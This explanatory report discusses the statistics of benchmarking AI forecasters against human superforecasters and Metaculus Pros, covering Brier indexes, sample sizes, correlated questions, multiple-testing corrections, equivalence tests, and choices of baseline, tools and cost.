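The superforecasters' overall Brier score of 0.086 converts to an index of 70.6. This means they did as well as someone who gives 70.6% to every event that happens and 29.4% to every event that doesn't, not that they got 70.6% of the questions right.

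The Institute first described the index as strictly proper, then published a correction after two readers pointed out that it isn't. With one question, the square root cancels the square and leaves the absolute gap between forecast and outcome, which rewards rounding to 0% or 100%. This incentive fades quickly as questions are added, and with ten independent questions the best report is very close to the honest one. The index ranks forecasters in the same order as their average Brier scores, because the Institute takes the square root only after averaging.

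The new scale did change the forecast of when AI would catch up. A straight line drawn through the best models' Brier scores met the superforecasters' score in March 2027, while one drawn through the index met it in May 2027, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on the other. (The gap had closed by July 2026, well ahead of both.)

The index has a more serious problem when people compare figures from different dates. Dominus worked out why the superforecasters' published score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 by August, even though they had made no new forecasts since 2024.

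On the 57 market questions that have resolved, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.0830 and the market's is 0.1003. Their score relative to the market is therefore −0.0173, and it hardly changes because their forecasts and those outcomes are fixed. (One more question resolved in July, which made a marginal difference.) To turn this into an index, ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of all the market questions in its pool, which was 0.056 in April and 0.077 in August:

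$$100\left(1-\sqrt{0.056-0.0173}\right) \approx 80.3, \qquad 100\left(1-\sqrt{0.077-0.0173}\right) \approx 75.6.$$

| Market questions | 9 April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty of the pool | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' score relative to the market | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Superforecasters' Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Index for copying the price on the due date | 76.3 | 72.3 |

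The pool had become 37% harder as more questions resolved, which lowered everyone's index. Cassi's system scored 76.6 in August, equivalent to about 81.5 on April's pool. Comparing its August score directly with the superforecasters' April score of 80.3 would therefore misleadingly suggest a clear human lead.

The ratio between two forecasters' scores also changes with the question pool. In April, Good Judgment converted the indexes back into Brier scores, 0.039 for the superforecasters and 0.059 for the nearest AI system, and wrote that the AI's error rate was about 50% larger. With August's pool, the same forecasts would give about 0.060 and 0.079, a difference of 33%. Dominus recommends quoting the score relative to the market, which doesn't depend on the pool.

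### How many questions does it take to detect a gap?

With a forecast $p$, a market price $b$ and an outcome $x$ (1 or 0), an entrant's edge over the price works out as $b^2 - p^2 - 2x(b-p)$, in which only $x$ is left to chance. If the event's true probability is $q$, the outcome has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so the edge has a standard deviation of

$$2\,|b-p|\sqrt{q(1-q)}.$$

For a 50% event and a disagreement of 15 percentage points, this is 0.15. Averaging over $n$ independent questions reduces it to $0.15/\sqrt{n}$.

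An organiser who uses a one-sided test at the 5% level, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real edge, needs that edge to be about 2.49 times this figure. Rearranging gives the rule in the Foresight Arena proposal by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov:

$$n \ge \frac{0.139}{\text{edge}^2}.$$

| True edge in Brier score | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 56 |
| 0.03 | 155 |
| 0.02 | 348 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 |
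| 0.005 | 5,567 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many questions. About 350 questions are enough to detect a gap of 0.02, which was the superforecasters' lead over the best model on ForecastBench in October 2025. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) compares AI agents on 229 resolved ForecastBench questions, which by this rule is enough to reliably detect gaps of about 0.025 or more.

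The rule assumes a typical disagreement of 15 points, and smaller disagreements require many more questions. If an entrant always gives the correct probability and differs from the market price by 15 points, their edge is 0.0225, and detecting it takes about 275 questions. If they differ by only 5 points, their edge is 0.0025, and detecting it takes about 2,500. An entrant who makes small, correct improvements to market prices is therefore very hard to tell from one who adds nothing.

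Nechepurenko and Shuvalov simulated 350 forecasts for each of several artificial agents. The three whose forecasts were tied to the true probabilities finished 0.003 to 0.005 ahead of the market, but none was significantly ahead. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov recommend at least 140 resolved forecasts before ranking agents at all.

*Who has the best probabilities* (MacKay, 2025) gives a similar rule for comparing two people. If their forecasts typically differ by $\delta$, the difference between their average Brier scores over $n$ questions has a standard deviation of at most $\delta/\sqrt{n}$. Over 100 questions, with forecasts about 10 points apart, only a gap above 0.02, or two standard deviations, is convincing. MacKay applied this to his department's contest at the University of York on the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup. He had won by 0.002 and concluded that he had probably been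 lucky.

These figures assume that both entrants answered the same questions. If they answered different sets, and each entrant's Brier score has a standard deviation of about 0.2 across questions, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.28 per question instead of at most 0.1. Each entrant would then need to answer roughly eight times as many questions, even if the sets were equally hard on average.

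Metaculus' Pro and bot teams answered the same questions. In spring 2026, the Pros led by 1.25 points over 99 questions, with a 95% interval about 7 points wide, which implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. With that much noise, an organiser would need about 1,300 questions, or 13 such seasons, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size. A year earlier, the standard deviation was about 42 points because the two teams disagreed more, but the Pros led by 20 points, so about 30 questions would have been enough.

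Early rankings are therefore unstable. Good Judgment reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but that three had fallen below them by mid-April as more questions resolved. Even after the 50-day wait to join the tournament leaderboard, only about 70% of the entries in the top quarter on market questions stay there, according to the Institute's own analysis as reported by Dominus.

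### Related questions count as fewer

All of these numbers assume independent questions. Several questions that depend on the same election may provide little more information than one.

A standard formula gives the size of the loss. If $n$ questions come in groups of $m$, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, they are worth

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent questions. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, 350 questions are worth about 117, and an organiser who needs the equivalent of 350 has to ask 1,050.

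Question counts can therefore mislead. The superforecasters' score on ForecastBench covers 57 market questions and 521 dataset questions. A round has only 250 dataset questions, so the 521 must include forecasts of the same series for several dates, and a series that is up after a week is often still up after a month. The two types also have equal weight in the overall score, so luck on the 57 market questions affects the result far more than their share of the questions suggests.

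The same problem arises when researchers compare several pairs of bots. Metaculus ran eight of its own bots with more and with less reasoning, and the higher-reasoning version won all eight comparisons. If the comparisons were independent coin flips, this would happen once in 256 times. But all the pairs answered the same questions, so the same lucky outcomes could have favored several of the higher-reasoning versions. Metaculus notes that this makes the result weaker than it looks.

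An organiser can give related questions less weight, as Metaculus does in its bot tournament. Metaculus found that without the weights, the same ten bots would have made the team in spring 2026, with the eighth and tenth swapping places. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov suggest keeping related questions together when estimating uncertainty, for example by resampling whole groups of them. Dominus resampled ForecastBench's questions one at a time, and all the superforecasters' questions date from a single day in July 2024, so the true uncertainty about their lead over the market is probably larger than the published interval.

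### Testing hundreds of entrants

When there is no real difference, a test at the 5% level gives a false positive one time in twenty. With 173 equally good bots, about nine would appear significantly better than average. With 20 bots, the chance of at least one false positive is 64% if the tests are independent.

The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. For the 527 ForecastBench entries that Dominus compared with the market, an entry would need a p-value below 0.000095. Dominus couldn't apply this correction, because 2,000 resamples can't produce a p-value below 0.0005.

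Dominus instead used the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position $k$ with $0.05 \times k/527$. The threshold becomes easier to meet as more entries do well. Cassi's p-value of 0.004 would have passed only if at least 43 entries had done that well against the market. Hardly any others came close, so its result was not significant after the correction.

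Metaculus faced the same issue when it asked the developers of its spring bots how the bots worked. It tested 33 features for a link with accuracy, and four had p-values below 0.05. Luck alone would produce one or two such results. After a correction for the number of tests, no link was significant, not even the strongest, which was for the use of GPT-5.4.

An organiser can avoid most of this problem by naming one main comparison before the season starts, such as Metaculus' bot team against its Pro team. The correction matters much more for a ranking of 173 individual bots.

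### Showing that two sides are equal

Metaculus wrote that its spring result "should not be confused with a tie". Establishing a tie takes an equivalence test, which starts by assuming that the sides differ by at least some margin and rejects that assumption only if the data rule it out. The organiser follows these steps:

1. Before the season, choose the largest gap that would be too small to matter, say 5 head-to-head points.
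2. After the season, test whether the data rule out the bots being 5 or more points behind.
3. Test separately whether the data rule out the bots being 5 or more points ahead.
4. Declare the sides equivalent only if both tests succeed at the 5% level.

This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. Some organisers might prefer to use the 95% interval, which is a little stricter.

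For spring 2026, the 90% interval runs from about −4.3 to 1.8. The two teams pass with a margin of 5 points, since the p-value is about 0.02 for the bots being 5 points behind and below 0.001 for the bots being 5 points ahead. They fail with a margin of 4 points, since the p-value for the bots being 4 points behind is about 0.07. Metaculus' analysis of the season doesn't set a margin, and anyone who chose one after seeing the interval could get either answer, so the result can't demonstrate that the teams are equal.

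Five points is also a generous margin. Even a 2-point margin corresponds to missing the true probability of a 50% event by about 10 percentage points each time. But narrower margins require more questions. If the sides are equal and the noise is as low as in spring 2026, an organiser needs about 110 questions for an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 5 points, and about 700 with a margin of 2. With the noise of a year earlier, even the 5-point margin would need about 600 questions.

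On ForecastBench, the human forecasts limit how precisely AI systems and superforecasters can be compared. The 95% interval for the superforecasters' edge over the market runs from 0.002 to 0.035, or about ±0.014 at the 90% level. Even if an AI system answered thousands of market questions and had almost no uncertainty in its own score, the Institute couldn't show that the system and the superforecasters were within 0.01 of each other, because only more human forecasts can narrow that interval.

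## Which humans should AI systems face, and on what terms?

New human forecasts would make these comparisons more precise, but an organiser must first decide who should make them and under what conditions. The table lists the main candidates and what a clear AI win over each would show.

| Human side | How AI stood in 2026 | What a clear AI win would show |
|---|---|---|
| Median member of the public | Ahead since 2025 | A model is a better source than a typical person |
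| Individual volunteers on Metaculus | First and second in the summer Cup | The best bots beat people who forecast as a hobby |
| Metaculus' community prediction | Close behind in May | A bot improves on a forecast that is already public |
| A single Pro | Six of ten Pros finished behind at least one bot in the summer | A bot could replace one skilled forecaster |
| A team of ten Pros | No detectable gap | Bots could replace a skilled team on short questions |
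| Superforecasters' 2024 answers | No detectable gap | AI beats superforecasters who answer once, mostly alone |
| Superforecasters who work in teams and update | Hardly tested | The strongest known human method has lost its edge |

Volunteers are an uneven comparison group because many of them barely take part. A simple Metaculus bot came 37th of 551 entrants in the summer 2025 Cup, in the top 7%, but also 37th of the 51 entrants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions. Metaculus, which reports both figures, considers such bots competitive with active forecasters but worse than the best ones.

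The volunteers' combined forecast is much harder to beat than their individual forecasts. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, the community prediction has ranked in the top ten on the site's global leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016.

Subject experts are another possible opponent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a 2022 contest with 169 participants, including superforecasters and specialists in risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. On the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall. An AI system that matches superforecasters may therefore match specialists too, at least on near-term questions, though 38 questions may be too few to detect a sizeable difference.

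An organiser also has to choose whether AI systems face individuals or groups. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 update thought it unfair to compare one model with the median of many superforecasters, since a crowd's median usually beats most of its members. The reader wanted individuals compared with individuals, or crowds with crowds. The objection was reasonable when the best AI entry was GPT-4.5 on its own, but Cassi's system, which later took the lead, is itself a crowd of several models.

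Whether a competition compares individuals or teams can change the result. In spring 2026, nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot, but the bot and Pro teams nearly tied. Combining forecasts probably helped the bots more, because the Pros had already read one another's forecasts and arguments.

### The superforecasters of July 2024

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, has made the most detailed criticisms of ForecastBench's human baseline.

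Good Judgment's main complaint is about how the superforecasters worked. They answered a large number of questions once, in mid-2024, mostly alone, with little updating and under what Good Judgment calls "severe time constraints". Good Judgment understands that the researchers assigned three superforecasters to each question and that about eight answered on average. Its own smallest commissions typically use 16 or more, along with structured methods of combining forecasts, red teams that look for flaws, and updates as news arrives. Good Judgment had no part in designing the study, so its account is second-hand.

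The number of forecasters is probably the least important of these differences. Suppose each forecaster misses the true probability by an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The average of $n$ forecasts then has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, going from 8 forecasters to 16 reduces the avoidable part of the expected Brier score by only about 6%, because a larger crowd cannot remove the errors its members share. Discussion might remove them if one member knows something the others have missed.

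Time pressure is a better objection because it affects only the human forecasters, who give less attention to their five-hundredth question than to their first.

The lack of updating is harder to judge. AI entries on ForecastBench do not revise their forecasts either, so the rule is the same for both sides. Good Judgment argues that the benchmark leaves out something superforecasters do well. But a bot can also update easily by rereading the news every hour, and AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, where entrants can revise their forecasts. Allowing updates might well have helped the AI side more.

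Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in February 2026. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench baseline by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. But many of the superforecasters who gave early dates thought that beating the baseline would mean little. One pointed out that with new AI systems tested every two weeks, "eventually one will fall under this mark by chance".

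A system that is worse than the superforecasters by one standard error still has a 16% chance of appearing better. Among ten such systems with independent luck, the chance that at least one appears better is 82%. The real figure is lower because the luck of systems that answer the same questions is correlated. Even so, the first system to pass a fixed mark has probably benefited from chance, and only its later results can show how much.

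Another superforecaster thought beating the median would be very hard, because the last bit of improvement requires excellent calibration across many odd types of question.

The Forecasting Research Institute itself warns that the comparison with the 2024 answers is becoming outdated. It also describes the superforecaster median as a reference point that AI could exceed. It promised a new round of superforecaster forecasts, which has yet to appear, along with revised dataset questions and questions answered with quantiles, the values that an outcome has a given probability of falling below. The quantile questions would partly answer Good Judgment's complaint that ForecastBench has only yes/no questions.

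New answers would remove the two-year gap but not address the complaint about working conditions. Good Judgment expects another round like the last to "merely reset the clock" and would prefer an ongoing contest in which people can update their forecasts.

Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares superforecasters with Polymarket on terms Good Judgment chose, using forecasts for 16 races from the day before the election. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and Polymarket had 0.101, assuming that the Democrat won in Alaska, which was still too close to call. If the Republican won, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130.

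Iowa, Ohio, Michigan and Kansas account for roughly four fifths of the first gap. In all four races, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a higher chance than Polymarket did, and the Democrat won. A small national swing toward the Republicans could have reversed the result, so the 16 races are closer to one observation than to 16. The comparison also had no AI entrant.

### How much would teamwork add?

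Good Judgment's strongest argument for a different baseline is that superforecasters normally work together. It cites randomised trials from the Good Judgment Project in which teams consistently beat individuals, though its reply to the Institute does not give the size of the effect.

The superforecasters' Brier score on ForecastBench was 0.081 in October 2025, and the Institute estimated at the time that the leading models were improving by 0.016 a year. If teamwork had reduced the superforecasters' score by 10%, to about 0.073, it would have delayed parity by about half a year. A 30% reduction would have delayed it by about a year and a half.

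The trial results also may not apply exactly to superforecasters. The project's comparison of teams with a prediction market, which also assigned people at random, left out superforecasters, so it shows only how teamwork affects ordinary volunteers. Superforecasters make fewer errors for teammates to catch, but they may also be better at catching each other's errors.

Metaculus' Pros, who work as a team, partly answer Good Judgment's objection. In July, Good Judgment cited the Pros' "large margin" over bots as evidence of human skill. The margin was large up to mid-2025 but had almost disappeared by spring 2026.

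### A bare model or a developer's system?

An organiser can also choose whether to test a model with a fixed prompt, which shows what almost anyone could get from it, or a system that a developer has built around one or more models.

Good software around a model makes a large difference. In Metaculus' fall 2025 tournament, the top five developer systems beat simple bots by 5 to 11 peer-score points per question. Metaculus estimates that models improve by about 0.9 points a month, so the software's advantage was equivalent to roughly nine months of model improvement. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. People who beat a bare model may therefore still lose to the same model with better software, and their win is weak evidence that they would beat the best AI available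 at the time.

Developers can also correct a system's forecasts after the model produces them. A common method, Platt scaling, fits a curve to past forecasts and outcomes and uses it to adjust new probabilities. Metaculus describes a study in which a system beat the human crowd on 177 past questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952. The crowd's forecasts had not been corrected in the same way, and without the correction the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd.

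The correction is a legitimate part of a forecasting system, but people's forecasts can benefit from it too. Good Judgment Project researchers made such adjustments when they combined their volunteers' forecasts. A fair contest would either use earlier data to correct both sides' forecasts or correct neither side's.

### Why the bot team has to qualify elsewhere

Metaculus picks its bot team on questions that the Pros do not answer, so luck on the shared questions does not affect which bots are chosen. To estimate the bias this avoids, suppose all 173 bots in spring 2026 had been equally good. Luck would typically move a bot's average score over the 99 shared questions by about 4 points. If that luck were independent across bots, the ten highest scorers would look about 8 points better than they were. Real bots differ in skill and share some of their luck, so the true bias would be smaller,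 but the Pros' lead that season was only 1.25 points.

The selection method had a large effect on which bots Metaculus chose. Only six of its ten were among the ten highest-scoring bots on the shared questions. Choosing by scores on those questions would have replaced the other four with cassi, jonahsingerbot, Panshul42 and hypotrochoid-bot, which had all just done well against the Pros. Choosing by the final leaderboard, which covers both sets of questions, would still have added cassi and jonahsingerbot.

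Pros also qualify on other questions, since Metaculus selects them for their records in past tournaments and for explaining their reasoning clearly. But the bots' qualifying questions run during the same season, so Metaculus knows the bot team only after the season ends. Someone who wanted advice from the ten best bots in January would have had to choose them by older results, and might have chosen a weaker team. Related questions can also fall on both sides of the split, so a little of the luck in qualifying carries over.

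### How many bots?

In spring 2026, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. A team of four did best, but the differences between these sizes were within the noise. Scores fell as teams grew larger, then levelled off at around 50 bots.

The summer season had the same pattern. Wilson reports that the top ten bots scored −0.26, teams of 30 or more did worse, and all 274 together scored −12.08. The bot team scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, so the median of all bots entered in 2026 was about as far behind the Pros as a selected team had been two years earlier, although the questions and the Pros' skill had changed in the meantime.

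The formula for combined errors explains why small teams do best. Bots read similar news and often use the same models, so their errors are probably highly correlated. With a correlation of 0.8, going from one bot to ten removes 18% of the error variance, while going from ten to 274 removes less than another 2%. That gain is too small to make up for the lower skill of the other 264 bots.

A team of all 274 bots is equivalent to a crowd of volunteers, so the fairest human opponent would be a crowd that anyone could join. Matching ten selected bots against ten selected Pros compares the best available on each side. Matching selected people against unselected bots, or the reverse, mostly measures the effect of selection.

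### Time, tools and money

People and AI systems can do different amounts of work in the same time. Pros get three days for each question and bots get 90 minutes, but de Neufville estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week. Preseen's system, for example, read Amharic election results in PDF files from Ethiopia's election board. However, AI systems still cannot read some web pages that people can.

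The way entrants submit forecasts can also favour one side. On a numeric question, a bot sends its whole probability distribution as data, while a person has to shape a curve on a screen. Metaculus once asked how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month and treated the answer as continuous. Some developers program their bots to put all the probability on whole numbers, which raises their scores without any better information about the answer. Metaculus now gives such questions a fixed list of possible values.

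Metaculus also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability within the question's range. The interface for people blocks such forecasts too, so Metaculus considers the two sides equal in this respect. But the rule protects the weakest bots, because a bot whose forecast is rejected may miss the question and score zero instead of losing many points.

The number of questions matters because people, unlike bots, get tired. The Pros answered 99 questions in spring 2026, a third of the bots' total. Asking them all 297 would have tripled the sample but might have made each human forecast worse, as Good Judgment says happened on ForecastBench.

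AI and human forecasters differ most in cost. In fall 2025, the 15 highest prize-winners in Metaculus' bot tournament spent about $1.40 per question running their bots, compared with $0.50 for the lower half of winners. At the higher rate, ten bots could answer 99 questions for about $1,400. If ten Pros spent half an hour on each question at $50 an hour, the same questions would cost about $25,000. Alexander estimates that hiring a superforecaster team for a problem costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

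Giving both sides the same budget per question would leave the human forecasters almost no time to think. That design would suit a client choosing which forecasts to buy. To find out whether AI has passed the best human forecasting, the organiser should instead let each side spend until more money stops improving its forecasts, and publish what each spent.

Development effort seems to matter less. Top-ten bots took from under 40 hours to more than four months of full-time work to build, and the time developers reported had almost no correlation with their scores (0.08). Hobbyists built seven of the ten best bots in spring 2026. Some developers also get help with running costs, though Metaculus warned before the summer season that it would probably ask participants to use fewer OpenAI credits, which had run out faster than those for other companies' models.

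Pay is also unequal. Metaculus pays its Pros and developers compete for prizes, but bots in the Metaculus Cup cannot win prizes. This could affect how hard each side tries, so an organiser should at least publish the terms.

### May the humans use AI?

Many human forecasters already use AI. Metaculus says its human forecasters, including Pros, use language models, and de Neufville says top forecasters use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. Good Judgment uses AI for tasks from writing questions to drafting reports, but always keeps people involved in its client forecasts. None of the three gives figures for how often forecasters use AI or how much it changes their answers.

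Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, improved forecasting accuracy by 24% to 28%. The participants were not Pros, who have less to gain from basic research help, but today's models are far better than GPT-4 Turbo.

A contest between bots and Pros is therefore a contest between AI alone and people with whatever AI help they choose, so the meaning of a tie depends on how much help the Pros used. If they relied heavily on AI in summer 2026, their near-tie with the bots suggests that human judgement added little to what the bots could already do. If they hardly used it, they roughly matched the bots by their own methods and might have beaten them with more AI help.

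A ban on AI use by human forecasters would be almost impossible to enforce when they work at home for three days, and ordinary search engines now include AI answers. A ban would also set AI systems against forecasters whom few clients would hire. But if organizers allow AI without recording its use, the results are hard to interpret.

Metaculus already requires developers to complete a survey about their bots before they can collect prizes. It could also ask the Pros to record, for each question, which AI tools they used and whether they saw an AI's probability before settling on their own. To measure directly how AI forecasts affect the Pros' scores, it could let each Pro consult them on a randomly chosen half of the questions and compare the Pro's scores on the two halves.
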